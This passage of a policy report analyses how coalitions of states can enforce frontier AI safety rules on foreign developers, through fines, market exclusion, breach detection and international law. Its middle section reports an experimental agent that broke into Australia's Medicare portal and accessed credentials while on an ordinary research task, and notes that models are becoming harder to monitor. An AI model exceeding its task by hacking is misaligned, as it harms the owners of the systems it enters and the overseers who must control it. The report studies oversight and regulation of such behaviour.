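If a fine is the only penalty, the developer ignores even the $1 billion rule. Adding the threat of exclusion makes it worthwhile to comply with that rule, but not with the $3 billion rule. A fine alone could not enforce the $3 billion rule even if the coalition caught every breach, because paying the $1.8 billion fine every year would be cheaper than complying.

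The same formula gives the share of the developer's business that the coalition needs. The developer prefers compliance to defiance when M is greater than C/p − F. For the $1 billion rule, M must exceed 1/0.3 − 1.8, or about $1.53 billion, which is about 6 percent of the developer's $24 billion worldwide profit. For the $3 billion rule, M must exceed $8.2 billion, or about 34 percent.

In a very small market, below about 3 percent in this example, leaving is cheaper than staying in breach, because staying risks a fine on worldwide revenue to protect very little profit. But if the coalition cannot collect the fine, leaving is never the cheapest choice, and the developer may as well keep selling until someone stops it.

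States gain from acting together because the developer then pays once to satisfy all of them. Suppose five states each account for 5 percent of its revenue, and each writes a different rule that costs $1 billion to meet. The expected loss from defying each state is $0.9 billion, so the developer defies all five. If they adopt a single rule, the developer can spend $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $2.34 billion. Hacker and colleagues similarly argued, though without calculations, that only a handful of "regulatory oligarchs" can enforce their rules abroad, and that other states that use foreign AI models can influence developers only by cooperating.

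The developer would also comply with the more expensive rule if the group kept its original 25 percent share but p rose from 30 to about 39 percent. Raising p may be easier than finding several more countries willing to shut out a popular product.

The example assumes that exclusion costs the developer a full year's profit. If the ban lasted four weeks, like Italy's ban on ChatGPT in 2023, the developer would lose only about $0.46 billion of profit, and its expected penalty would fall to $0.68 billion. If caught, it would also have to spend $1 billion on compliance to get back in, which brings the expected cost of defiance to $0.98 billion. Waiting to be caught would be slightly cheaper than complying from the start. So a ban that ends as soon as the developer complies works well for fixing a known breach but gives other developers little reason to comply in advance.

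### What outside markets are worth to developers

The calculation depends most on how much of their AI profit developers earn in each region, but there is little public evidence on this. Alphabet, Google's owner, reported that Europe, the Middle East and Africa brought in 29 percent of its revenue in 2024. Most of that revenue came from advertising, and the region is much larger than any likely coalition there. If AI revenue is spread similarly, a coalition built around the EU could plausibly pass the 6 percent mark in the example, but reaching 34 percent would probably require large markets in Asia as well.

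*The EU AI Act's Costs to American Innovation* (Nagrath, 2026) reports that American chatbots get more than 95 percent of European chatbot traffic and Chinese ones get 0.03 percent. The American share shows how much Europeans depend on American products, but not how much American developers depend on Europe, since a developer could have nearly all of Europe's users and still earn most of its money at home.

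The second number suggests that a Chinese developer has little to lose in Europe. With M close to zero, even a cheap rule may not be worth following, which fits DeepSeek's initial refusal to accept the Italian regulator's authority. Nagrath also reports that only 2 percent of German companies that use AI rely on DeepSeek, while more than 76 percent rely on American models. Traffic figures miss people who download a Chinese model and run it themselves, but those users may pay the developer nothing, in which case they give a coalition no extra leverage over it.

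For a company that earns most of its money from other products, a fine based on total turnover can be larger than all the profit at stake from AI. Nagrath, writing for a Washington think tank critical of the Act, gives the example of Microsoft, which had revenue of $281.7 billion in its 2025 financial year. Its AI business was bringing in about $13 billion a year in early 2025. She cites the Act's highest ceiling of 7 percent, but the 3 percent ceiling for general-purpose models would still allow a fine of about $8.5 billion.

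If Microsoft earned 25 percent of that AI revenue in the coalition's markets and kept 40 percent of that share as profit (the example's invented figures), M would be $1.3 billion and the expected cost of defiance about $2.9 billion. Microsoft would comply with a rule that cost $1 billion. If the rule cost $3 billion, it would withdraw its AI products from those markets and keep selling everything else there. Nagrath objects that such fines are unfair to American companies and would drain money from research. A coalition that raises the fine makes defiance less attractive but does not make compliance cheaper than leaving.

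### AI products delayed or withheld in Europe

Large technology companies have kept individual AI products out of Europe, usually for months rather than permanently. Google opened its chatbot Bard to users in about 180 countries in May 2023 but did not launch it in the EU until July, after Ireland's data protection regulator had raised concerns. In June 2024 Meta postponed the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, when the same regulator asked it not to train on Europeans' public posts. Meta released a reduced, text-only version in March 2025.

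Apple said in June 2024 that it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features from the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law. The features reached iPhones there the following spring, about five months after their American release. OpenAI released its video generator Sora in the United States in December 2024 and in the EU at the end of February 2025.

Meta also withheld some models from European developers. When it released the Llama 3.2 family of models in September 2024, it licensed the text-only versions to people and companies based in the EU, but not the versions that could process images. Meta had blamed unpredictable European regulation.

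None of these companies left Europe altogether, but their cases show that withdrawing one product is a realistic choice when a company can keep the rest of its European business. They are weaker evidence about frontier safety rules, because the disputes were mainly over privacy and competition law. A company may also blame regulation for a delay that has other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing translations.

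Legal uncertainty alone can lead a developer to delay a product. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* argues that companies in the EU face overlapping risks under the AI Act, privacy law, product safety law and liability law, without a clear standard of care. They may therefore rationally hold back a product even when the technology is ready.

The calculation assumes that a developer that complies is safe from punishment. Suppose instead that vague rules leave a compliant developer with a 20 percent chance of punishment, compared with 30 percent for one that ignores them. Complying with the $1 billion rule would then cost $2.56 billion on average, more than the $2.34 billion average cost of defiance. The coalition therefore has to convince developers that it won't punish those that comply.

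### Rivals, reputation and customers who cannot switch

The cost of a delay depends on what competitors do in the meantime. Suppose a new model would raise the developer's worldwide profit by a quarter, or $6 billion a year. Three months of extra testing would cost $1.5 billion if the developer delayed the launch everywhere, but less than $0.4 billion if it delayed only in the coalition. The real cost could be much higher, because customers who move to a rival during those months may not come back. It could also be close to zero if every rival has to pass the same tests, so a coalition can lower the cost by applying its rule to all frontier developers at once.

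Complying can improve a developer's reputation with customers, which offsets some of the burden of compliance. Hacker and colleagues point out that businesses that build products on a model benefit when its developer is regulated, since they get a safer product and can share liability with the developer. A hospital or bank might choose a model that has passed the coalition's tests even where no law requires it. The effect will be smaller for developers whose customers mostly care about price or performance, and a developer could lose favour at home if it appeared to give in to foreign regulators.

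The formula treats exclusion as automatic once the coalition catches a breach. Its most serious omission is the harm that exclusion does to the coalition's own states and customers. In an essay on how such states should import AI, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues that they need frontier models and have almost no chance of building their own. Without frontier models, their companies would lose to rivals with better AI. Their governments would struggle to process a flood of AI-written filings and legal challenges, and their armed forces and cyber defenders would face attackers with stronger tools.

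A developer that accepts this argument may expect a coalition to back down. If it thinks there is only a one-in-four chance that detection will lead to exclusion, the expected cost of defiance in the example falls from $2.34 billion to $0.99 billion. That is slightly less than the cost of complying with the cheaper rule, so the developer no longer complies with either rule.

Following Leicht's advice for avoiding dependence on one supplier would also make the threat to exclude a developer more believable. He recommends contracts that prevent lock-in, software that lets customers switch models, and a less advanced developer such as Mistral as a shared fallback for European allies. A coalition could then exclude one developer and move its customers to another that had complied. Excluding every American developer at once would be much harder, and Leicht notes that freely downloadable models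 are usually a generation behind the best. The threat is therefore strongest when at least one frontier developer has already accepted the rules and can serve the others' customers.

### Bradford's conditions for the Brussels Effect

The calculation so far covers only what a developer does inside the coalition. Outside states also need to know whether it will make its models safer elsewhere, because someone in a country with no rules can use a model to attack a hospital in a country with strict ones.

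The best-known theory of how rules spread this way is what Bradford calls the Brussels Effect in *Exporting Standards* (2014). Companies adjust to the EU's rules to sell there, then find it cheaper to follow the same rules everywhere, so no foreign government has to agree. The companies would often prefer a different rule, but they comply because they expect losing the EU market to cost more.

Bradford gives five conditions. The state must have a large market, the capacity to regulate it, and a willingness to enforce strict rules. The rules must apply to something that cannot easily move away, such as consumers rather than capital. The company's conduct or product must also be "non-divisible", meaning that following different standards in different markets would be illegal, technically impossible or too expensive.

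The EU meets the first condition better than any other outside authority, with about 450 million consumers. Its regulatory capacity is less certain. In 2024 Hacker and colleagues compared the €46.5 million planned for the EU AI Office with the equivalent of €116 million for Britain's testing institute. The EU's rules are strict, but its willingness to enforce them against frontier developers is largely untested. Schwab and colleagues cite Leicht's argument that this enforcement is politically fragile and that earlier technology rules worked abroad partly because they attracted little political attention.

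AI only partly meets the condition that the target of regulation cannot move. A developer cannot move its European customers, so rules on sales have a fixed target. But it can choose where to train and test its models, and it can use a model internally without selling it in Europe. The theory therefore gives a coalition much less reason to expect rules on internal deployment (a developer's use of a model inside the company) to work than rules on products.

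Bradford wrote that leaving the EU market is "rarely" an option. This still seems true of whole companies, but the decisions by Google, Meta and Apple show it is less true of single AI products.

Researchers have doubted for years that the Brussels Effect would be strong in AI. Young's *Wrestling Referees* (2022) argued that people who assume the effect applies throughout digital technology overstate the EU's influence in many areas and overlook it in others. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicted a limited effect while the Act was still a proposal. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* later found that few countries had copied the Act. Peru had passed two similar laws, but analysts doubted it had the oversight to make them work.

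The fact that few governments have copied the EU's rules is weak evidence about what developers do. Bradford treats the two separately, and says companies often follow an EU rule worldwide even when no other government adopts it. For frontier AI, whether developers do this depends mostly on her last condition.

### One model or several?

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) breaks the developer's decision into two steps. The developer first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell one compliant product everywhere or a compliant version in the EU and another version elsewhere. The rules spread beyond the EU only if keeping two versions costs more than applying the EU's standard worldwide.

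Joel Christoph, a researcher at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that AI companies can cheaply meet one standard in Europe and a lower one elsewhere. Schwab and colleagues summarise his case by comparing AI rules with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. To comply with the GDPR, companies rebuilt the systems that collect and store personal data, after which they saved nothing by running a weaker system elsewhere. An AI developer, by contrast, can sell the same trained model everywhere and vary only the documents that come with it, giving European customers full risk assessments and others the minimum their own laws require. This adds little cost because the developer has already paid for the model, which is the expensive part.

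Schwab and colleagues also report that M. V. Iradukunda had argued the opposite on the ILINA Program's blog in October 2025. Iradukunda's argument concerns the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show how they will meet the AI Act's duties. The Code's safety measures apply to the model itself, not to each product built on it. Iradukunda argued that developers that sign the Code would apply it worldwide, because a separate model for each market would be expensive.

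The disagreement is narrower than it first appears. Christoph accepts that frontier models may be an exception, since rules to reduce their risks could eventually require changes to the model itself. And Iradukunda's argument covers only companies that sign the Code. The answer also differs from one duty to another. The OECD lists adversarial testing, cybersecurity, incident reporting and evaluation among the Code's requirements, and a developer could confine some of these to Europe much more easily than others:

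- It can send incident reports to Brussels and to nobody else.
- It cannot easily protect a model's weights from theft in Europe alone, because a thief could copy the same weights from a data centre in another country.
- It can evaluate a model once and learn something about every copy. But it can respond to a bad result by delaying the European release and selling the model elsewhere.
- It can add safety filters for users in some countries only, much as OpenAI added its age check for Italian users.
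- It can retrain a model to remove a dangerous ability and sell that version only in the coalition, but then has to test, maintain and serve two models.

On this reading, Christoph is right about reports, filters and release dates, while Iradukunda is right about security and probably about training. The products withheld in Europe support Christoph more, since the companies varied features, licences and dates by region. But none of those cases involved a rule that required a safer model, so they don't directly test Iradukunda's claim.

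A reporting format can spread to other countries if it is convenient. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, describes a compliance team that must choose between a report for Europe alone and one that regulators elsewhere can also use. He proposes a standard summary that gives the model version, the evaluators' access and methods, and the dangers they tested for. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge the result without ordering a new test, and the developer would not have to prepare a separate report for each regulator. This would reduce C for every member of a coalition, though mostly the part that comes from testing and documentation.

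Rules that require a different model create a harder trade-off. Suppose a safety requirement makes a model 10 percent less profitable. In the earlier example, applying it only in the coalition would cost the developer $0.6 billion a year, plus the expense of a second version. Applying it worldwide would cost $2.4 billion, slightly more than the $2.34 billion the developer can expect to lose through defiance. If a second version is cheap, the developer complies in the coalition and keeps the original model elsewhere. If a second version is too expensive, the developer has a reason to break the rule. The Brussels Effect works only when changing the model everywhere costs less than keeping two versions and less than the expected penalty.

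Timing can widen that range. Christoph argued in April that EU requirements could shape frontier models only if the EU specified them early enough. A developer that knows a requirement before a training run can design the data and safety training around it. If the EU adds the requirement after the model is finished, the developer has to pay for retraining and a second round of tests, and a filter for European users becomes the cheaper response.

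## How would outside states discover a breach?

The chance of catching a developer (p in the calculation above) depends heavily on the type of breach. A regulator with an ordinary customer account can find out in an afternoon that a chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent. But the regulator may never find out that the developer skipped a safety test, protected the model's weights badly or lost control of an AI agent in its own laboratory.

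### What outsiders can see

A released model is the easiest thing to check, because anyone can test it and others can repeat the test. Missing documents are also easy to notice if the law requires the developer to publish them, as the EU does with summaries of training data. Companies that build products on a model can help with both, since they are likely to notice if documentation never arrives or an update weakens the model's safeguards. The European Commission has opened a complaints tool, as well as a separate channel where such companies can report the developer of a general-purpose model, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

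A state may miss harm even on its own territory, because the victim of a computer intrusion may not notice it or may not know that an AI agent was responsible. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions from the attack in July, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. By contrast, the Australian government learned of a break-in at one of its websites twelve weeks afterwards, from the company whose agent had done it.

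### The Medicare case

The website belonged to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system, and published statistics for researchers. The agent ran on an unreleased, experimental OpenAI model. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) describes the agent's task as a research question about government spending per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When the agent had trouble getting the figures, it found a way to run commands on the server without a password.

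Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages, which the government released to parliament on 23 November.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data (18 June in the United States) |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident, during a review of old runs that followed the Hugging Face attack |
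| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability, informs the Australian Signals Directorate (a cyber intelligence agency) and takes the portal offline |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident |
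| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it in New York |
| 29 September | OpenAI apologises |

The prime minister's office heard of the break-in 92 days after it happened. For roughly the first 54 days, OpenAI apparently did not know about it. The company then took about 29 days to email the Australian government, which took another nine to inform the prime minister's office. A duty to report incidents promptly would have shortened only the 29 days, because a company can't report what it has not found. To shorten the first 54 days, Australia would have needed a rule requiring OpenAI to monitor its test agents while they were running.

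OpenAI's first report also seems to have been wrong on one point. The company wrote on 10 September that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, such as passwords, and a briefing for the responsible minister repeated this eight days later. But according to Anews, OpenAI said on 29 September that the model had accessed credentials, among other things. By then Services Australia was checking its own server logs against OpenAI's notification, so the government had some independent evidence, but it had not known to look for it in June.

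Officials also had reasons to keep the incident quiet. The head of information security at Services Australia planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. If a coalition member did the same, its partners might not learn of an incident that also affected them, unless the members had already agreed to share evidence.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. He said the company would now notify affected parties immediately, was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would support mandatory reporting of breaches (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, 2026). The first two measures are voluntary, and Australia has no comparable way to check whether another developer has done such a review.

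### What the European Commission knew

The EU already requires developers to report such incidents immediately, according to cash.ch. In July, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed them on the first hacking incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

By November the Commission was less satisfied. Commissioner Virkkunen told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents but the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO. She said it had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. Her remarks don't necessarily contradict the July account, since the companies may have reported the first attacks promptly and missed others. Anthropic found its three incidents only when it went back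 through more than 140,000 evaluation runs, according to Hardwareluxx.

Reporting rules can also miss small incidents that reveal a serious problem. Schwab and colleagues cite researchers who compared the EU AI Act with California's frontier AI law and found no duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the jurisdictions they surveyed. Australian officials rated the Medicare break-in as "low" impact, but an agent that breaks into a server to answer a question about skin medicines is alarming mainly because of what it might do with a harder task. A reporting rule based on damage could miss such an incident.

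According to Uuk, the Commission's November questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, which followed up on its formal requests in August, also covered reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. Developers monitor agents partly by recording their actions and partly by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. If that reasoning becomes unreadable, or stops matching what the model does, the developer loses a way to notice misconduct, and so does any regulator that relies on the developer's records. A coalition with strong powers to demand logs could then find nothing useful in them.

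### Evidence of hidden breaches

Four kinds of breach are mostly invisible from outside, and each calls for different evidence.

| Hidden breach | Most promising evidence | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Bad training practice | Compulsory documents, checked against computing records | Tests or data that the documents leave out |
| Weak security | An independent audit on site; whistleblowers | Faults that appear after the audit |
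| Risky internal deployment | Internal usage logs; interviews with staff; whistleblowers | Uses that nobody logged |
| Incidents during testing | The developer's run logs; the victim's server logs | Incidents that neither side noticed |

Documents are the easiest evidence to obtain and the easiest for a developer to make look good. Three European organisations raised this problem with the AI Act in an open letter to EU leaders published in November. The letter's signatories want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing use and test results, because the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, Uuk reports. The AI Office can interview a company's employees during an investigation, according to Financial Express' *Europe’s stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. An interviewer can ask why a test is missing from a report.

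Regulators could use cloud companies' records to check developers' claims about training. Suppose a developer claims that a model stayed below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. An advanced AI chip performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would reach the threshold in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If invoices showed that the developer had rented 10,000 chips for three months, the regulator would have good reason to ask how it had used them. The developer might have an innocent explanation, because the same chips can train several small models or serve customers.

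Chip suppliers know even less than cloud companies. Their sales records put an upper limit on how much computing a company could have done, but don't show what it did. Neither sales records nor cloud records show whether the training was safe. If a developer runs its own data centres in its home country, outside states also have no cloud company to ask.

An independent auditor can examine things that never appear in such records, including who can copy a model's weights and whether an alarm goes off when someone tries. The usual weakness is that the developer chooses and pays the auditor. A coalition could reduce this problem by keeping its own list of approved auditors and assigning one to each developer, at the developer's expense.

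Whistleblowers are the best chance of discovering something that no regulator knew to ask about. The Commission has a confidential reporting tool for them, but most of the people with useful knowledge work in the United States or China, where EU law can do little to stop an employer from dismissing them. California's frontier AI law protects certain safety staff who report dangers to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities or within the company, but it doesn't list reports to Brussels. A coalition could offer legal help and money to people who lose their jobs, but colleagues can often guess the source when only a few people knew the secret. It also seems likely that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the Medicare break-in before August, in which case no whistleblower could have told Australia about it sooner.

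### Models used only inside the company

A market access condition takes effect when a developer offers a model for sale. That made sense for products such as toys and cars, which mostly endanger people after they leave the factory. But a developer may use its most capable AI model internally for months, to write software or do AI research, before selling it. During that time, an AI agent with an internet connection can reach a server in Canberra from a laboratory in California.

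The EU AI Act has this gap. According to its preamble, the duties on models should not apply to a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. The Act also exempts most testing before release. The Commission claims authority over escaped models, but this would allow a penalty after an incident without requiring any precautions beforehand. Strict rules on sale could make the gap worse, because a developer that postpones a European launch until its model can pass the safety tests can keep using that model internally in the meantime.

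One remedy is to impose duties for the whole life of a model, starting with training. The EU partly does this. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10²⁵ threshold, which may be before training ends, and the Commission's guidelines treat the first large training run as the start of the model's life. These duties probably don't cover a model that the developer never intends to offer in Europe. A coalition could cover those models too, but it would then be claiming authority over work inside another country's laboratories without being any better able to observe it. Employees would, however, have a definite breach to report, and a developer could be penalised for concealing an incident as well as for causing it.

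The coalition controls access to its own markets, so it could require disclosure before a developer sells a model there. The developer would have to hand over a record of how it had used the model internally, what tests it had run and what had gone wrong. California already requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, so part of this record exists, and the coalition could ask for a copy.

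However, the disclosure would come late, and a rule that covered only models on sale would miss any model that never reached the market. The agent that entered the Medicare portal may have been such a model. The condition would therefore have to cover every frontier model a company runs, including those it doesn't sell. OpenAI would then have had to report the Medicare incident, once it knew about it, before launching any new model in the coalition.

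The third remedy is inspection by agreement, in which a developer contracts to let the coalition's inspectors into its offices and computer systems. The inspectors could observe internal use as it happened, and the developer's consent would avoid much of the argument about jurisdiction. They would probably not have caught the Medicare break-in themselves, since OpenAI's own review covered "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age. But they could have found out in June whether anyone was monitoring those runs. However, a developer can narrow the agreement, or end it when the inspectors find something embarrassing.

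Requiring disclosure before sale looks like the best starting point for outside states, because they can block the sale if a developer refuses. They could also make inspection a condition of sale, so that a developer that turned inspectors away would lose access to the market. Neither measure would put much pressure on a developer with few customers in the coalition, and duties that last for a model's whole life would also be hardest to enforce against such a developer.

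### The testing network

Several outside states already cooperate on tests through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes with ten members, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya, Australia and the United States. Its members compare methods and run joint exercises, which helps them agree on what a result means.

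For the first exercise, in 2024, the institutes used Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model whose weights anyone could download. They can examine an open model like this thoroughly, including with its safeguards removed, without anyone's permission. A later exercise tested models in ten languages, which is useful work for an international group because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

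A closed model, whose weights the developer keeps private, is harder to examine because testing it before release, or without its safety filters, generally requires the developer's cooperation. Even the EU was in this position in May 2026, when OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* argued that the offer showed how far European regulators depended on companies volunteering access. The AI Office has since gained the power to demand access, but mainly for models on the European market. Membership in the network doesn't give the other members that power, and joint testing doesn't entitle them to see training data, security arrangements or the logs of internal agents.

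etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is also building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' statements. The environments need to be secure because evaluators can lose control of agents too. Schwab and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions against real systems and people across ten of its own evaluation runs. A coalition that wants developers to report incidents during testing should therefore require the same of its own institutes.

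The Medicare case suggests that the institutes should test whether an agent will hack without being told to. Nobody had asked the agent to hack anything. It was working on an ordinary research question and ran into an obstacle. A test of hacking skill would have shown only that it could break in. Institutes could give agents ordinary tasks in a simulated network, block the legitimate way to get the answer and record what they do. They could do this today with any agent they can buy, but to test an experimental model like the one OpenAI was using in June, they would first have to know that it existed.

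## Does international law allow outside states to act?

International law leaves outside states fairly free to write rules for foreign AI developers, but gives them almost no power to enforce those rules in a developer's home state. Lawyers distinguish three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the power to make rules about conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is a court's power to decide whether someone broke a rule. Jurisdiction to enforce is the power to make that person obey, for example by seizing money or searching an office.

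### How far a state's rules reach

The classic ruling on these powers is the *Lotus* case of 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had struck a Turkish ship in international waters the year before, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer on watch after the *Lotus* docked in Constantinople. The Permanent Court of International Justice ruled for Turkey on its president's casting vote. It held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory without permission, but has wide discretion to apply its laws to people and events abroad. Turkey could try the officer because he had come ashore there. If he had stayed in France, Turkey would have needed the French government to hand him over.

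Governments now generally expect a state to show some link to the conduct it regulates. The territorial ground covers conduct on the state's territory, including transactions started abroad and completed there. A developer that sells a subscription to a customer in Madrid does business in Spain even if its servers are in Texas. The EU AI Act relies mainly on this ground, since its duties for general-purpose models apply to companies that offer those models in the EU.

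Under the effects ground, a state can regulate conduct entirely abroad that has substantial effects at home. American courts did much to develop this ground. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a federal appeals court held that US competition law covered agreements between foreign companies abroad if the companies meant to affect American imports and succeeded. In a 2017 case about the chipmaker Intel, the EU's Court of Justice accepted a similar test, which requires the effects to be foreseeable, immediate and substantial. The US government would therefore have trouble arguing that other states can never regulate what American companies do in the United States.

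An AI agent that breaks into a server in Canberra from a laboratory in California has an obvious effect in Australia. A skipped safety test has no effect there until something goes wrong, and a small chance of a future disaster is hard to describe as an immediate effect. A coalition would have a stronger legal case for making testing a condition of sale than for declaring untested research in California illegal.

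Hacker and colleagues call jurisdiction in the digital sphere "almost unbounded". That is roughly true of a state's power to make rules, but its power to enforce them is largely limited to its own territory. A coalition's officials cannot search an office in San Francisco, for example. Even if the developer agrees to an inspection, inspectors acting as public officials may need the home state's permission.

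### Fines and foreign courts

If the European regulators that fined Clearview AI asked an American court to collect, they would face an old common-law rule, which Chief Justice John Marshall stated in 1825: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." In *Wisconsin v Pelican Insurance Co* (1888), the US Supreme Court applied the rule to a state's lawsuits for money penalties as well as to criminal cases. A fine under the AI Act is a money penalty imposed by a public authority, so an American court would almost certainly refuse to collect it.

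The Supreme Court explained the limits of the rule in *Huntington v. Attrill* (1892). Collis Huntington had lent $100,000 to a New York company. One of its directors, Henry Attrill, swore that investors had paid in all of the company's capital when they had paid in none, so a New York law made him personally liable for the company's debts. Huntington won a judgment for $100,240 in New York and tried to collect it in Maryland, but Maryland's highest court refused to enforce it because it considered the liability a penalty.

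The Supreme Court disagreed. It asked whether the New York law was meant to punish an offence against the public or to give a remedy to a person harmed by the offence, and found that it gave creditors a remedy. A court asked to collect the money decides this question for itself, so a coalition could not turn a fine into compensation by renaming it.

*Huntington* suggests that outside states should let victims sue. If an AI agent damaged a hospital's computers in Oslo, a California court would be more likely to enforce a Norwegian judgment ordering the developer to pay for the repairs than a fine of the same size. The court would still check that the Norwegian court had proper authority over the developer, and a shield law could require it to refuse even if it did. Compensation also does little to enforce precautions, because a developer that skips a test owes no damages until someone is harmed.

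### Market access under trade law

A coalition can close its own market without going through a foreign court. The main legal constraint on this is trade law, particularly the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on services, which probably covers access to an AI model over the internet. WTO members must not favour services from one member over similar services from another. In sectors they have promised to open, they must also treat foreign suppliers no worse than their own.

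A rule can discriminate without mentioning nationality if it puts foreign companies at a competitive disadvantage in practice. A frontier safety rule would fall mostly on American and Chinese companies, but that alone does not prove discrimination, because they also build most of the models that pose the risk. A threshold that spares the coalition's own companies could prove it. For example, a coalition that included France and Canada and regulated only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations might exempt Mistral and Cohere while covering their larger rivals. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ is easier to defend because it is more likely to cover European models too.

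If a rule does discriminate, a state can still defend it as necessary to protect public order or human life and health. The public-order exception requires a genuine and sufficiently serious threat to a fundamental interest of society. AI help with biological weapons would surely qualify, but the state would have to show that its rule reduced the danger and that no less restrictive measure would do. It must also apply the rule without arbitrary discrimination or disguised protectionism, which has been the harder requirement to meet in practice.

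In *US–Gambling*, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws that stopped its online casinos from serving customers in the United States. The WTO's Appellate Body found in 2005 that the United States had promised to open its gambling market and had broken that promise by completely banning remote supply. It accepted that the laws were necessary to protect public morals or public order, but found that the United States had not shown that it applied them fairly, because another law appeared to let American companies take remote bets on horse races. A coalition could therefore ban an unsafe foreign AI service only if it also banned equally unsafe local ones.

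*US–Shrimp* is closer to AI safety in one respect, because it concerned how foreigners made a product. The United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require nets to have an escape route for sea turtles, even though the nets made no difference to the shrimp themselves. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted that such a condition on market access could be legitimate. It still ruled against the United States for requiring every country to adopt essentially the US programme, negotiating seriously with some countries but not others, and giving exporters no fair hearing. The United States then agreed to accept other programmes that protected turtles equally well and opened talks with the countries it had left out. The Appellate Body upheld the revised measure in 2001.

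The WTO's shrimp rulings support letting a coalition set conditions on how a developer trains or protects a model, even if the finished product looks the same to customers. They also suggest that the coalition should accept equivalent tests by American or Chinese institutes, offer talks to both governments, and give developers reasons for its decisions and a right of appeal. Requiring every developer to use a coalition laboratory would be riskier than accepting equivalent tests.

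Trade rulings have limited force, whichever side wins. In 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to withhold trade concessions worth $21 million a year from the United States, but this did not persuade the United States to open its gambling market. The United States has also blocked new appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has had too few members to hear an appeal since December 2019. A government can therefore stall a case by appealing.

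### The case against a home state that tolerates danger

Outside states could also argue that the home government has broken international law by letting a developer carry on. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, wrote the standard rules on state responsibility and published a detailed commentary. The Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001) reproduces the rules. They are not a treaty and, as Tams (2002) records, the UN General Assembly merely took note of them and commended them to governments, though courts often rely on them.

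A private company's acts normally do not count as its government's acts. Under Articles 8 and 11 they do if the company was following the state's instructions, was under its direction or control, or did something that the state later adopted as its own. But Article 2 covers omissions as well as actions, so a government can be responsible for its own failure to stop someone else. The argument runs like this:

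1. A state must use due diligence, meaning reasonable care, to prevent activities on its territory from causing serious harm in other states.
2. The home state knew that its developers' AI systems posed such a risk.
3. It could have acted to reduce the risk.
4. It failed to do so, and serious harm followed.

If all four premises hold, the home state has breached its own duty and owes reparation.

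The duty of due diligence comes largely from two cases. In *Trail Smelter*, fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged land in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal decided in 1941 that no state may permit the use of its territory to cause serious injury by fumes in another state, and it ordered controls on the plant. In *Corfu Channel*, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships in 1946 and killed more than forty sailors. The International Court of Justice did not establish who had laid the mines, but it held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

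It is uncertain whether this duty extends from fumes and mines to software. Canada had agreed to compensate the United States before the tribunal sat, which weakens *Trail Smelter* as a precedent. Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway have said that due diligence is a binding duty in cyberspace, but Britain and New Zealand have said they are not convinced, so likely coalition partners disagree. No AI treaty clearly settles the question. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) notes that many international initiatives rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

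The outside states could also cite the International Court of Justice's 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, in which the court said that a state can be responsible for failing to regulate private companies' emissions. A court could reason similarly about AI, but the opinion rests on a long history of environmental law, and AI has no comparable body of law.

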